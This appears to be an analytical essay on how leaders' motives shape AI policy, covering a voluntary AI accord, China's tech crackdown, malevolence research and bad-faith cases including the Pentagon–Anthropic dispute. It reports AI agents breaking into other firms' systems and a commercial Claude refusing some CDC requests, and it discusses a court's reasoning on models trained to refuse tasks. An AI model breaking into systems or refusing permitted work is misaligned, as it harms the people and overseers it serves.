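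In the one-page accord, companies promise internal controls on what their models can do, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", set no penalties or timetable.

Zuckerberg, Huang, Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI president Greg Brockman signed. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign, nor did the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir.

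The personalist model explains some of this. A company head with access wrote the first draft of a policy that would apply to his own company and its competitors, and it took about a week. Zuckerberg's standing with Trump had also changed. Meta suspended Trump's accounts after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, and four years later it paid $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the suspension.

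Other details fit personalist rule less well. Zuckerberg's reported conversation at the dinner resembles ordinary lobbying, because it was with the Speaker of the House, who can help or block legislation. Amodei signed although Anthropic had spent much of the year in disputes with the administration, so he was an unlikely recipient if signing was a reward for loyalty. If signing was tribute, Microsoft and Amazon were able to withhold it.

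Ordinary interests explain the pledge's content well enough. The companies had recently disclosed that AI agents had broken into other firms' systems, and AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* describes the meeting as an attempt to address public fears. A voluntary pledge gave Trump something to announce and put little burden on the companies, since they were already doing some of what it covered. In July 2023, President Biden had obtained similar promises, including outside testing of models, from seven companies, Amazon and Microsoft among them. An analyst who knew only the interests involved could have predicted another pledge of this kind, but not who would write it or which large companies would be missing.

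Critics quoted by AP doubted that self-policing would work. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only liability, regulation and an end to the race among developers would reduce the danger. The accord said its steps might later become law.

Officials have since filled in some of what the one page left out. On December 3, the White House said that the six companies had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. As with the H200 sales, officials have had to supply the details after a deal was made at the top. The commitments remain voluntary, so a company, or Trump, could still abandon them fairly easily.

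### Jack Ma and the technology crackdown

China is a harder test, because its leader, Xi Jinping, has fewer rivals and outsiders know less about how he decides. On October 24, 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop mentality" and that global banking rules were out of date. Ma also controlled Ant Group, a payments and lending company that was about to raise more than $34 billion in the largest share sale ever. Regulators summoned Ma on November 2 and stopped the sale the next day, two days before trading was due to start. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Xi had made the decision himself after reading about the speech.

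The regulators had good reasons of their own. Ant had arranged about 2.1 trillion yuan of loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books, so banks and investors would bear most of the losses if borrowers defaulted. On the day they summoned Ma, regulators published draft rules that would make online lenders fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. If that rule had applied to all of Ant's lending, its share would have risen from about 42 billion yuan to 630 billion. Investors who bought the shares days earlier would have paid for a business about to become much less profitable.

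Officials had also begun tightening the rules before Ma spoke, so his insult to the regulators could not have caused those first steps. The antitrust agency proposed amendments covering internet companies in January 2020, and the central bank issued rules for financial conglomerates that September.

The timing is harder to explain without Xi. China's securities regulator had approved the share sale on October 21, three days before the speech. The banking regulators may have had different worries from the securities regulator and won the argument late, which would fit the bureaucratic model. But settling that argument before the approval would have been less embarrassing, and the speech is the most obvious change after it.

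The campaign then spread. In April 2021 the antitrust agency fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for pressing merchants to sell only on its sites. That July the internet regulator began investigating the ride-hailing company Didi two days after it listed in New York, and the government barred companies from tutoring children in school subjects for profit. Each measure had a legitimate purpose. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *High Wire* (2024) that agencies were lenient while the leadership favored the industry, and all became harsh once the leadership signaled a change. On this account, Xi determined the direction and timing, while much of the content came from the agencies' existing plans and ambitions.

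Technology companies lost more than a trillion dollars in market value before Beijing promised in March 2022 to support them and make regulation more predictable. So the leadership could respond to bad results, perhaps because share prices are hard to hide. Xi still secured a third term as party leader that October. In February 2025, after DeepSeek's success, he invited Ma and other entrepreneurs to Beijing and urged them to help the economy grow.

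## Ideology and malevolence: leaders whose goals are not self-interest

Xi's campaign against the technology companies may also have come from conviction. Party leaders spoke at the time of stopping the "disorderly expansion of capital", and someone who believed in that aim would have accepted large stock market losses to achieve it. The ideological model explains policy by such convictions about how the world works and what is right, held even when they damage the actor's interests. If Xi held such a conviction, it had a limit, because he courted entrepreneurs again once the economy weakened.

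### Beliefs and final goals

"Whoever reaches AGI first will dominate the world" is a belief about cause and effect, so it changes the probabilities in the expected-utility formula. Suppose a leader thinks a rival's AGI would do the country 100 units of harm if it brought lasting dominance and none otherwise, and that racing would prevent this harm but do 30 units of its own. The leader races if the chance of dominance seems higher than 30%. Two leaders who want the same things will disagree about whether to race if one puts that chance at 20% and the other at 60%, and new evidence could lead them to agree.

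A final goal changes the utilities instead. Someone may refuse to trade a holy city or the purity of a nation for anything, a commitment psychologists call a sacred value. Fearon's remedy for indivisible stakes, adding money to the deal, can then backfire. In experiments with Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees, the psychologist Jeremy Ginges and colleagues found that adding money to a peace deal made people with sacred values oppose it more, while a symbolic sacrifice by the other side made them oppose it less. A negotiator who thinks such people are holding out for a higher price can therefore increase their opposition by raising the offer.

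A leader's belief can look like a goal from outside. John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, believed that the Soviet Union was implacably hostile. The political scientist Ole Holsti found that Dulles explained away conciliatory Soviet moves as tricks or signs of weakness. Evidence could hardly change this belief, so it affected policy much as a fixed goal would have.

### Reading beliefs from speeches

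Political scientists have tried to measure leaders' beliefs with operational code analysis. An operational code is a person's beliefs about what politics is like and how best to act in it. Nathan Leites developed the idea after the Second World War, when the US government wanted help understanding how the Bolsheviks negotiated. Alexander George later reduced it to ten questions. Five are about the political world, such as whether it is basically harmonious or full of conflict and how much control people have over history. The other five are about how to act in it, such as when to act and how to limit risks.

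Early analysts answered these questions by reading widely and using their judgment. A later group counted verbs. For each transitive verb in a speech, a coder or a computer notes whether the speaker's own side or somebody else is acting, and scores the action:

| | Words | Deeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | Support +1, promise +2 | Reward +3 |
| **Hostile** | Oppose −1, threaten −2 | Punish −3 |

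Putin's remark that "we are using force against the bandits" scores −3 for his own side. If a speech describes others as cooperative 30 times and hostile 10 times, the speaker's view of the political world scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the same speech describes 20 actions by the speaker's own side, the speaker's sense of control scores 20 ÷ (20 + 40), or about 0.33.

Walker, Schafer and Young (1999), in *Presidential Operational Codes and Foreign Policy Conflicts in the Post-Cold War World*, compared such scores with what two presidents did. They coded 12 speeches by George H. W. Bush and 8 by Bill Clinton, then used the same scale for 159 American moves in Panama, the Persian Gulf, Haiti and Bosnia. The two men's codes were very similar, but Clinton's looked more flexible. His administration also responded more to its opponents. In Haiti, American moves averaged +0.4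 after a cooperative move by the other side and −10.1 after a hostile one. (A move can score below −3 because its score is the sum of several words and deeds.) In Panama, the Bush administration's moves averaged −5.0 after cooperative moves and −3.6 after hostile ones, so it was no gentler when the other side cooperated.

This is weak evidence that the method can predict anything. Each president faced only one conflict with a very weak opponent, so the sharpest contrast is between Haiti and Panama, which differed in many other ways. The speeches also came from the same years as the conflicts. A harder test would fit the link between speech and conduct on some presidents and use it to predict the conduct of others. The speech data for this exist, since *Operational Code Analysis and Foreign Policy Roles* introduces a set of codes for American presidents going back to the early 1800s.

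The largest study of a single leader, Dyson and Parent's *The operational code approach to profiling political leaders* (2018), is less encouraging. They analyzed more than a million words that Putin spoke on foreign policy from his first day as acting president to the end of 2016. His view of the political world scored 0.48, with higher scores meaning a friendlier view. Eleven leaders of mainstream powers also averaged 0.48, and five leaders of rogue states averaged 0.15. Putin was far more hostile when he spoke about terrorism, and he had a stronger sense of control than either group. Dyson and Parent concluded that he feared disorder above all and was an opportunist rather than a strategist.

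Dyson and Parent based the second conclusion partly on timing. When Putin spoke about the United States, the European Union and NATO, his score averaged 0.54 before 2014 and 0.22 from 2014 to 2016. The hostility appeared after he intervened in Ukraine, so they think his complaints about NATO were a justification he found afterwards. But if the hostility appeared only then, an analyst who calculated the scores at the start of 2014, weeks before he seized Crimea, would have seen an ordinary leader of a major power. Putin may also have been hostile all along and hidden it. Dyson and Parent acknowledge that they had only his public speech, and that an opportunist is hard to predict.

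The method is also limited for AI policy, because counting verbs can show that a president sees the world as hostile but not whether he thinks AGI is near or what he thinks it would do for the country that built it. To find that out, an analyst has to look at what officials have said about AI and where they got their ideas.

### How the race with China became a belief in Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea of an AI race to 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind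 Chinese ones. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI and for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the belief became more specific. Several of Biden's officials came to think that AGI was close and would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. Amodei argued in 2024 that democracies should work together to develop AI quickly and keep the best chips from their rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the survival of the free world was at stake, and soon afterwards started an investment fund that now manages more than $1.5 billion.

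Like the previous administration, Trump's officials believed in an AI race, but they defined winning differently. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. For Sacks, winning meant that the world would run on American technology. If Sacks is right, selling chips to China can help the United States win, while anyone who expects the first AGI to decide everything will think such sales help the United States lose. An analyst who knew what each administration meant by winning could have made a good guess that one would restrict chips and the other would sell the H200, but knowing only that both believed in a race would not have been enough.

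Many China specialists doubt that Beijing is racing to build AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says that its leaders treat AI as a tool for economic, political and social goals. China's main AI strategy focuses on using the technology throughout industry and does not mention AGI, and the five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways to develop AGI. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state project would probably require. However, the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and the AI company Zhipu have said that they want to build AGI, although Zhipu has raised only about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

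The specialists' case is strong but not conclusive, because published plans would not reveal a secret program. China's closeness to the United States in AI also matters, whatever its intentions. Ferren, in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, cites estimates that the best Chinese models are three to eight months behind the best American ones, though China could be this close without aiming at the same goal.

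The belief has also been useful to the people who spread it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". OpenAI's proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to loosen copyright rules on training data. Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere, and discloses that its main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, funded two of the research groups that influenced Biden's policy. Profit is poor evidence of insincerity, because someone who believed the argument would also invest in chips, energy and data centers, as Aschenbrenner's fund does.

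### Deregulation and the turn to oversight

On his first day in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers to share the results of safety tests with the government. Sacks said the order had hamstrung American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. The ideological model fits this decision well, but so does self-interest, since several large technology companies had each given $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund and many of them wanted lighter rules. Both models would have predicted the decision, so it is not evidence that either is better.

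The July 2025 order against "woke AI" is a better test. It required federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, and described diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI. This put a new condition on companies that the administration was otherwise freeing from rules, with no obvious gain in wealth or military power. Conviction explains the order more easily than the national interest does. But it could also have been an easy way to please voters, so it doesn't prove that the officials behind it would have sacrificed much for their principles.

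The ideological model did worse in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model so good at finding flaws in software that the company at first gave it only to selected organizations. Ferren describes the White House's response as a "remarkable about-face", from aggressive deregulation to an agenda that gave more weight to risk. Officials wanted American companies and agencies to use such models to repair as much software as possible before adversaries had similar ones. Orders and directives followed in May and June, and by December six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors.

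Someone who had studied the administration's principles in January 2026 would have expected it to keep leaving the companies alone. The president was the same, and his officials still wanted to beat China, but their estimate of what the models could do seems to have changed. This suggests that they had opposed oversight because of a belief, which a demonstration could change, and not as a final goal. Sacks's departure that year may also help explain the shift.

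A self-interested government that learns of a new danger to its banks and power grids should become more careful, so the rational-actor model correctly predicts the direction of the change. It is less able to explain why years of earlier warnings had so little effect. A defender of the ideological model could argue that conviction made officials ignore the warnings until they saw the danger for themselves. This is plausible, but the ideological model is useful for forecasting only if it can predict what kind of evidence would change officials' minds.

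### Malevolent leaders

Some existential-risk researchers have dropped the assumption of self-interest. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) studies leaders with very high levels of some or all of four traits. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate others for power or wealth. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance and a need for admiration. Psychopathy combines callousness, boldness and a lack of guilt, and sadism is pleasure in other people's suffering. Everyone has these traits to some degree, and the paper uses "malevolent" only for the extreme.

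Althaus and Baumann's main examples of malevolent leaders are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. After a group of men plotted to kill Hitler, he had their executions filmed and reportedly watched the film repeatedly. Such cruelty brought him no more security or wealth than the executions alone. Althaus and Baumann argue that a malevolent person in charge of an advanced AI project would be more likely to ignore warning signs, make threats and refuse compromise. A powerful AI that obeyed orders might also let such a person rule permanently.

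Althaus and Baumann are only "somewhat confident" that malevolent leaders worsen the broad conditions, such as international conflict, that make catastrophe more likely. They acknowledge that the evidence is weak. Malevolent dictators presided over some of the worst atrocities in history, but extremist ideas or political instability may have mattered more. Historians may also look harder for signs of cruelty in a leader who caused great harm.

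Althaus and Baumann think that cruel, manipulative people with good self-control are probably more dangerous than the impulsive officials the critics worry about, because they can hide what they are. Such a leader could satisfy every requirement of expected utility theory. An analyst could still assume the wrong goals, and watching for outbursts would not reveal the mistake.

One remedy they propose is a test of malevolence that people cannot cheat, perhaps based on the judgments of former colleagues. Even a good test could flag more innocent people than malevolent ones. Suppose 1% of candidates for high office are malevolent, and a test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Among 1,000 candidates, it would flag 9 malevolent people and about 50 others, so roughly 85% of those flagged would be innocent.

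### Ideological fanaticism

In a later study, Althaus and several co-authors turned from personality to belief and defined ideological fanaticism by three criteria: absolute certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a good "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including violence. Fanatics need not be malevolent, since many are willing to die for their cause, while malevolent people usually put themselves first.

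The study's best-known claim is that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. The two exceptions are King Leopold's rule in the Congo, which the study attributes mainly to greed, and the First World War, which it attributes mainly to competition among great powers. The study lists 116 events that each killed more than 100,000 people, 266 million in all. The ten deadliest account for 68% of the total. It counts only intentional killing, because its authors think this reveals what people want for its own sake. It therefore leaves out the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed around 30 million, but includes Stalin's famine in Ukraine, which they believe he made worse on purpose.

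One reader objected that counting only intentional deaths made the result circular. The authors replied that people also kill intentionally for land, money or strategic advantage, as the two exceptions show, and that adding famines would not change the result much. The reply is reasonable, but the ranking shows only how often fanaticism was present when an atrocity happened. Judging how dangerous fanatics are also requires knowing what share of fanatical governments committed no atrocity, and how that compares with the share among other governments.

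Another reader thought that imbalances of power were the real cause. In this view, the Mongols and the European colonizers killed on a vast scale because they could, and ideology was often incidental. The authors answered that the United States had enormous power from about 1990 to 2015, a fairly peaceful period, so what the powerful value matters more. The reader replied that nobody can guarantee that a powerful actor's values will stay good, so spreading power out is safer. This argument fits Weeks's finding that dictators whom insiders can punish start fewer disputes, at least when those insiders are civilians.

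A third objection came from an Indonesian sociologist, who pointed out that Western governments had encouraged the killing of between 500,000 and a million people in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966 while presenting themselves as defenders of freedom. The reply was that the United States did bear substantial responsibility, but that the cause was fanatical anti-communism, which violated liberal principles. Someone else compared this to Marxists who disown Stalin. The reply to that was that liberal states have courts, elections and a free press that can expose such crimes. This is a good defense of liberal institutions, but the exchange also shows how flexible the label "fanatical" is. If people who already know the outcome decide which motives were fanatical, they may find fanaticism wherever the killing was worst. Coders who judged each government's ideology without knowing its death toll would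 provide better evidence.

The paper also uses Fearon's theory of war to argue that fanaticism worsens four of the five main causes of war, all except private information. Fanatics overestimate their chances, treat stakes as sacred, and tend to create dictatorships whose leaders do not bear the costs of war. Other states also believe fanatics' threats more readily than their promises, which makes a settlement harder to reach.

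In a six-country survey about eternal punishment, between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan both agreed that people should create hell if it did not exist and said separately that some people deserve to suffer forever. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, between 19% and 25% did. The exact figures deserve little trust, because the questions were hypothetical and about two-thirds of the 3,082 participants had to be excluded. But they suggest that a wish to punish others without any benefit to oneself is not confined to a few tyrants.

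### How far this answers the critics

This work is a clear exception to the critics' first premise, that existential-risk analysis assumes self-interest. Althaus and his co-authors have written at length about leaders who want to dominate, punish or purify, and they recommend keeping advanced AI away from such people. Another reader warned that concern for the distant future could itself produce fanatics who think the high stakes justify anything. Althaus and his co-authors share this worry.

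But this work does little to correct the models of the AI race. The fanaticism study names only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies. Together they have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output. The study describes China's government as authoritarian but largely pragmatic, and it raises concerns about polarization in the United States without calling its government fanatical. An analyst who accepted all of this could still assume fairly ordinary motives for the two countries that matter most in the race models.

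The critics mostly worry about officials who are vain, vindictive or quick to anger, and who are subject to laws and courts. These officials fall between the self-interested states in the race models and the dictators in these studies. Because malevolence and fanaticism are matters of degree, the same concepts could in principle apply to them. But the evidence comes mainly from mass murderers such as Stalin, so it is a poor guide to whether a vindictive elected president would keep an AI treaty.

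## Bad faith: stated reasons and promises that are not meant

A president who signs an AI treaty without meaning to keep it acts in bad faith, as does one who gives a false reason for a decision. A false reason is a pretext if it is lawful or respectable and hides the real one. Bad faith depends on what the speaker believed and intended at the time, so outsiders usually have to infer it.

An official who gives a wrong reason by honest mistake, or who makes a sincere promise and abandons it when circumstances change, can appear to be acting in bad faith. Earlier evidence can rule out these explanations. For example, the official may have ordered the forbidden work to start before promising not to do it, or may have had a report on their desk that contradicted the stated reason. Hard bargaining is closer to bad faith, because a negotiator who threatens to walk out may not intend to, but the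 other side expects such threats and discounts them. Bargaining becomes bad faith when a negotiator wants the other side to rely on a false promise, or keeps talking only to gain time.

Selective enforcement is the hardest kind of bad faith to tell apart from good faith. Suppose a tax agency audits a newspaper that has underpaid its taxes. The stated reason is true, and the auditors may believe in the rule, but the audit is still a pretext if the agency knowingly ignores pro-government newspapers that owe as much.

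### Cheap promises

Rational-actor models can include liars, as Fearon's account of war does. In such models, a promise is informative only if an honest actor is more likely to make it than a dishonest one.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 70% chance that its rival is honest and would honor a treaty. If an honest rival and a cheating one would both sign, the signature leaves that chance at 70%. Now suppose the treaty requires surprise inspections, which an honest rival would have a 90% chance of accepting and a cheating one a 30% chance. Acceptance raises the chance that the rival is honest to 0.63 ÷ (0.63 + 0.09), or about 88%.

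Analysts go wrong when they put the stated reason into the model as the actor's goal. If a government says it is blocking a foreign product because it is unsafe, an analyst who believes this will expect the ban to end once the product passes better safety tests. If the government is really protecting a domestic company, officials will find another objection when the product passes. The model's logic may be sound, but the analyst's prediction will be wrong because the assumed goal was wrong.

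### The Soviet biological weapons program

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It ratified the convention in March 1975. Between those dates, Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that made vaccines and antibiotics but also secretly developed weapons. The government was already expanding its weapons program when it ratified the ban, so a later change of mind cannot explain the expansion.

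By some estimates, the whole program employed about 60,000 people at its peak, working on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. Ken Alibek ran a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan and later became Biopreparat's deputy head. He said the plant could have made about 300 tons of anthrax in under a year if war came. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992, and defectors have reasons to exaggerate, but Americans who later visited Stepnogorsk found ten 20,000-liter fermenters.

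Biopreparat made real medicines, which provided an innocent explanation for its staff and equipment. Much of its production capacity stood idle in peacetime, so there was less to find. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson at first found this plausible. In the early 1990s he led a team that investigated in the city and showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day, a pattern that contaminated meat could not explain.

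Many Soviet officials believed that the United States was cheating too, and that President Richard Nixon's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons was a cover story. They had some grounds for suspicion, since a Senate committee revealed in 1975 that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin against Nixon's order. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that American intelligence also fed Moscow false reports of a secret American program, though the public evidence for this is thin. Alibek believed the American program existed until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991. The belief that the Americans were cheating made the Soviet program easier to justify at home, but the Soviet promise was still insincere.

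The convention had no inspectors. A country could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. American officials accused Moscow of violations in the 1980s but did not know the scale of the program until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991 and left convinced that the work was offensive, although their hosts insisted it was defensive.

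Regular visits could probably have exposed Stepnogorsk, where the fermenters stood near bunkers for filling bombs. Inspectors would have had more trouble with small laboratories, where vaccine research and weapons research can use the same equipment. If a country has 50 plants, 5 of them illicit, and inspectors visit 10 at random, they have a 69% chance of visiting at least one illicit plant. If they recognize an illicit plant only half the time, their chance of catching the country falls to 42%. If the weapons work is at military sites they cannot enter, the chance is zero. Russia never opened its main military laboratories to Western inspectors, even after President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the program in 1992.

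### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Motives are harder to establish in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, where two courts have drawn opposite conclusions from much the same events. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two bans.

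The Pentagon mainly argued that the president and the officials he appoints should choose how the armed forces fight, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. It also said it had no interest in mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Legally unsound, dangerous precedent’*. A Washington Examiner column, *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy* (2026), compared Anthropic's terms to Boeing selling a fighter jet with a list of things the buyer could not bomb.

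Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He worried that this could be dangerous in the middle of an operation. Officials also pointed out that in 2025 a commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a problem that Anthropic then worked to fix.

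Anthropic replied that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. Amodei said the company had never objected to particular military operations, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable. He then gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate government systems. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth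 announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. The Pentagon formalized the designation on March 3 under two laws.

Hegseth's two threats make sense as hard bargaining, since either would hurt Anthropic, but they contradict each other as claims about danger, because one treats Claude as a hazard and the other as indispensable. If the Pentagon's real motive had been fear of sabotage, we would also expect it to have broken off contact. Instead, on March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. A wish for access to Claude on the Pentagon's own terms explains this email better than fear of sabotage does. The Pentagon had also given itself six months to phase Claude out, but this is weaker evidence that it didn't fear sabotage, because armed forces can't replace their software overnight.

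### Amodei's memo on the "real reasons"

In a memo to employees on February 27, which soon leaked, Amodei wrote that the "real reasons" for the administration's dislike of Anthropic were that it had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise", as he said Altman had (Tangermann, *Dario Amodei Says Trump Is Mad*). He also listed the company's support for AI regulation and its refusal to give up its two limits. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a political committee that supports Trump, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within a day of Anthropic's exclusion. An administration official answered that nobody could be sure Claude wasn't "secretly carrying out Dario's agenda".

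The memo is good evidence of what Amodei believed but weak evidence of officials' motives, because he was guessing just after they had cut off his company. Amodei said Anthropic had never donated to Trump, yet the Pentagon had given it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, so the missing donations cannot explain the timing by themselves. Comparing the two companies' contracts would be a better test. The terms might explain the different treatment if OpenAI agreed to allow every lawful use, but not if it got essentially the same limits that the Pentagon refused Anthropic.

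Critics have also guessed at Amodei's motives. The Washington Examiner column suggested that he wanted regulation to keep out competitors. This is equally an inference, and Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. But its reported valuation has since passed $900 billion, so taking a stand may not have cost it much.

### What the courts found

Anthropic sued in two courts because each law requires challenges to be filed in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing them in public. Lin relied heavily on the officials' own words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written in a four-page memo that the risk increased as the company became more hostile in the press.

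Lin also concluded that the security reasons appeared to be pretexts. Michael's memo was the only analysis behind the designation, and he wrote it on the first business day after Hegseth announced the decision. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic. The stated reasons then changed. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. A week later he no longer made this claim, and Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot access its models once the Pentagon has installed them. The government then relied on the risk that Anthropic would secretly tamper with a future version.

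Anthropic called this "a supply-chain risk designation in search of a justification" in a brief quoted by Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign*. The government asked judges to defer to Hegseth's assessment of a future danger and said the assessment was based on months of dealings with the company.

On September 25, a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld Anthropic's exclusion under the second law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a company can do this by training a model to refuse tasks, even if it means no harm. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the two judges saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".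 They cited the company's ability to train and update Claude and the earlier refusals as evidence of the risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Katsas and Rao found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused the clause, not because of anything the company said. Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints their argument. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had hired it anyway. After Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for safeguards on AI weapons, the Pentagon kept negotiating and acted only when the talks failed.

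Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deliberate subversion by deception, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). She would have decided the case for Anthropic on that ground alone, so she did not address retaliation.

The two courts agree more than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Lin had reasonably found no hostile intent by Anthropic, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Only the law before Lin requires an "adversary". The courts disagree instead about what officials would have done if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly.

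Katsas's timeline is strong evidence that Anthropic's general advocacy did not provoke the Pentagon. But Amodei announced his final refusal in public, so the timeline can't show whether the Pentagon was reacting to the refusal or to the publicity. Lin's evidence is stronger on the severity of the response. A refused clause explains why a buyer would change suppliers, but not why Hegseth told contractors to end even unrelated business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that this order had no basis in law. Lin reviewed the order, while the D.C. Circuit was deciding only on the narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. The contract dispute may well explain the exclusion, and a wish to punish Anthropic may well explain the rest of the response.

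Neither court established what Hegseth privately believed. Lin ruled on written evidence without a trial. Katsas asked whether the department's fear was reasonable, and it could have been reasonable even if Hegseth did not share it. Lin also did not decide whether the government had discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint, and she rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

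Even if Lin is right, the punishment may have been calculated. The Pentagon buys from many AI companies, and punishing one harshly could discourage the others from asking for their own limits. An analyst could fit this into a rational-actor model by assuming that the Pentagon's goal was bargaining power rather than protection from sabotage.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' Pentagon work, but the ruling does not bar other agencies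 from using Claude. Relations at the top were less hostile than the litigation. Trump said he was having dinner with Amodei two days after the ruling, as Finley (2026) reported in *Trump said he would dine with Anthropic CEO amid mounting AI debate*.

### Reading every concession as a trick

People who have learned to expect bad faith can also see it everywhere. In *The Belief System and National Images* (1962), Holsti described how Dulles distrusted Soviet concessions. Dulles's view of how hostile the Soviet Union was varied mainly with how strong and successful he thought it was. When Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men, he suggested that the men might go to work on atomic weapons. Holsti called this way of thinking an "inherent bad faith" model.

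Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is sincere. If the observer expects a sincere rival to make a certain concession 80% of the time and an insincere one 20% of the time, seeing the concession should raise that estimate to 50%. An observer who expects an insincere rival to concede as often as a sincere one learns nothing from the concession and stays at 20%, however many similar ones follow.

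Suspicion of bad faith is often well founded. Iraq hid a biological weapons program from UN inspectors until 1995, so American officials had good reason to distrust Saddam in 2003. By then he no longer had such weapons, but officials took the inspectors' failure to find any as a sign that he had hidden them well.

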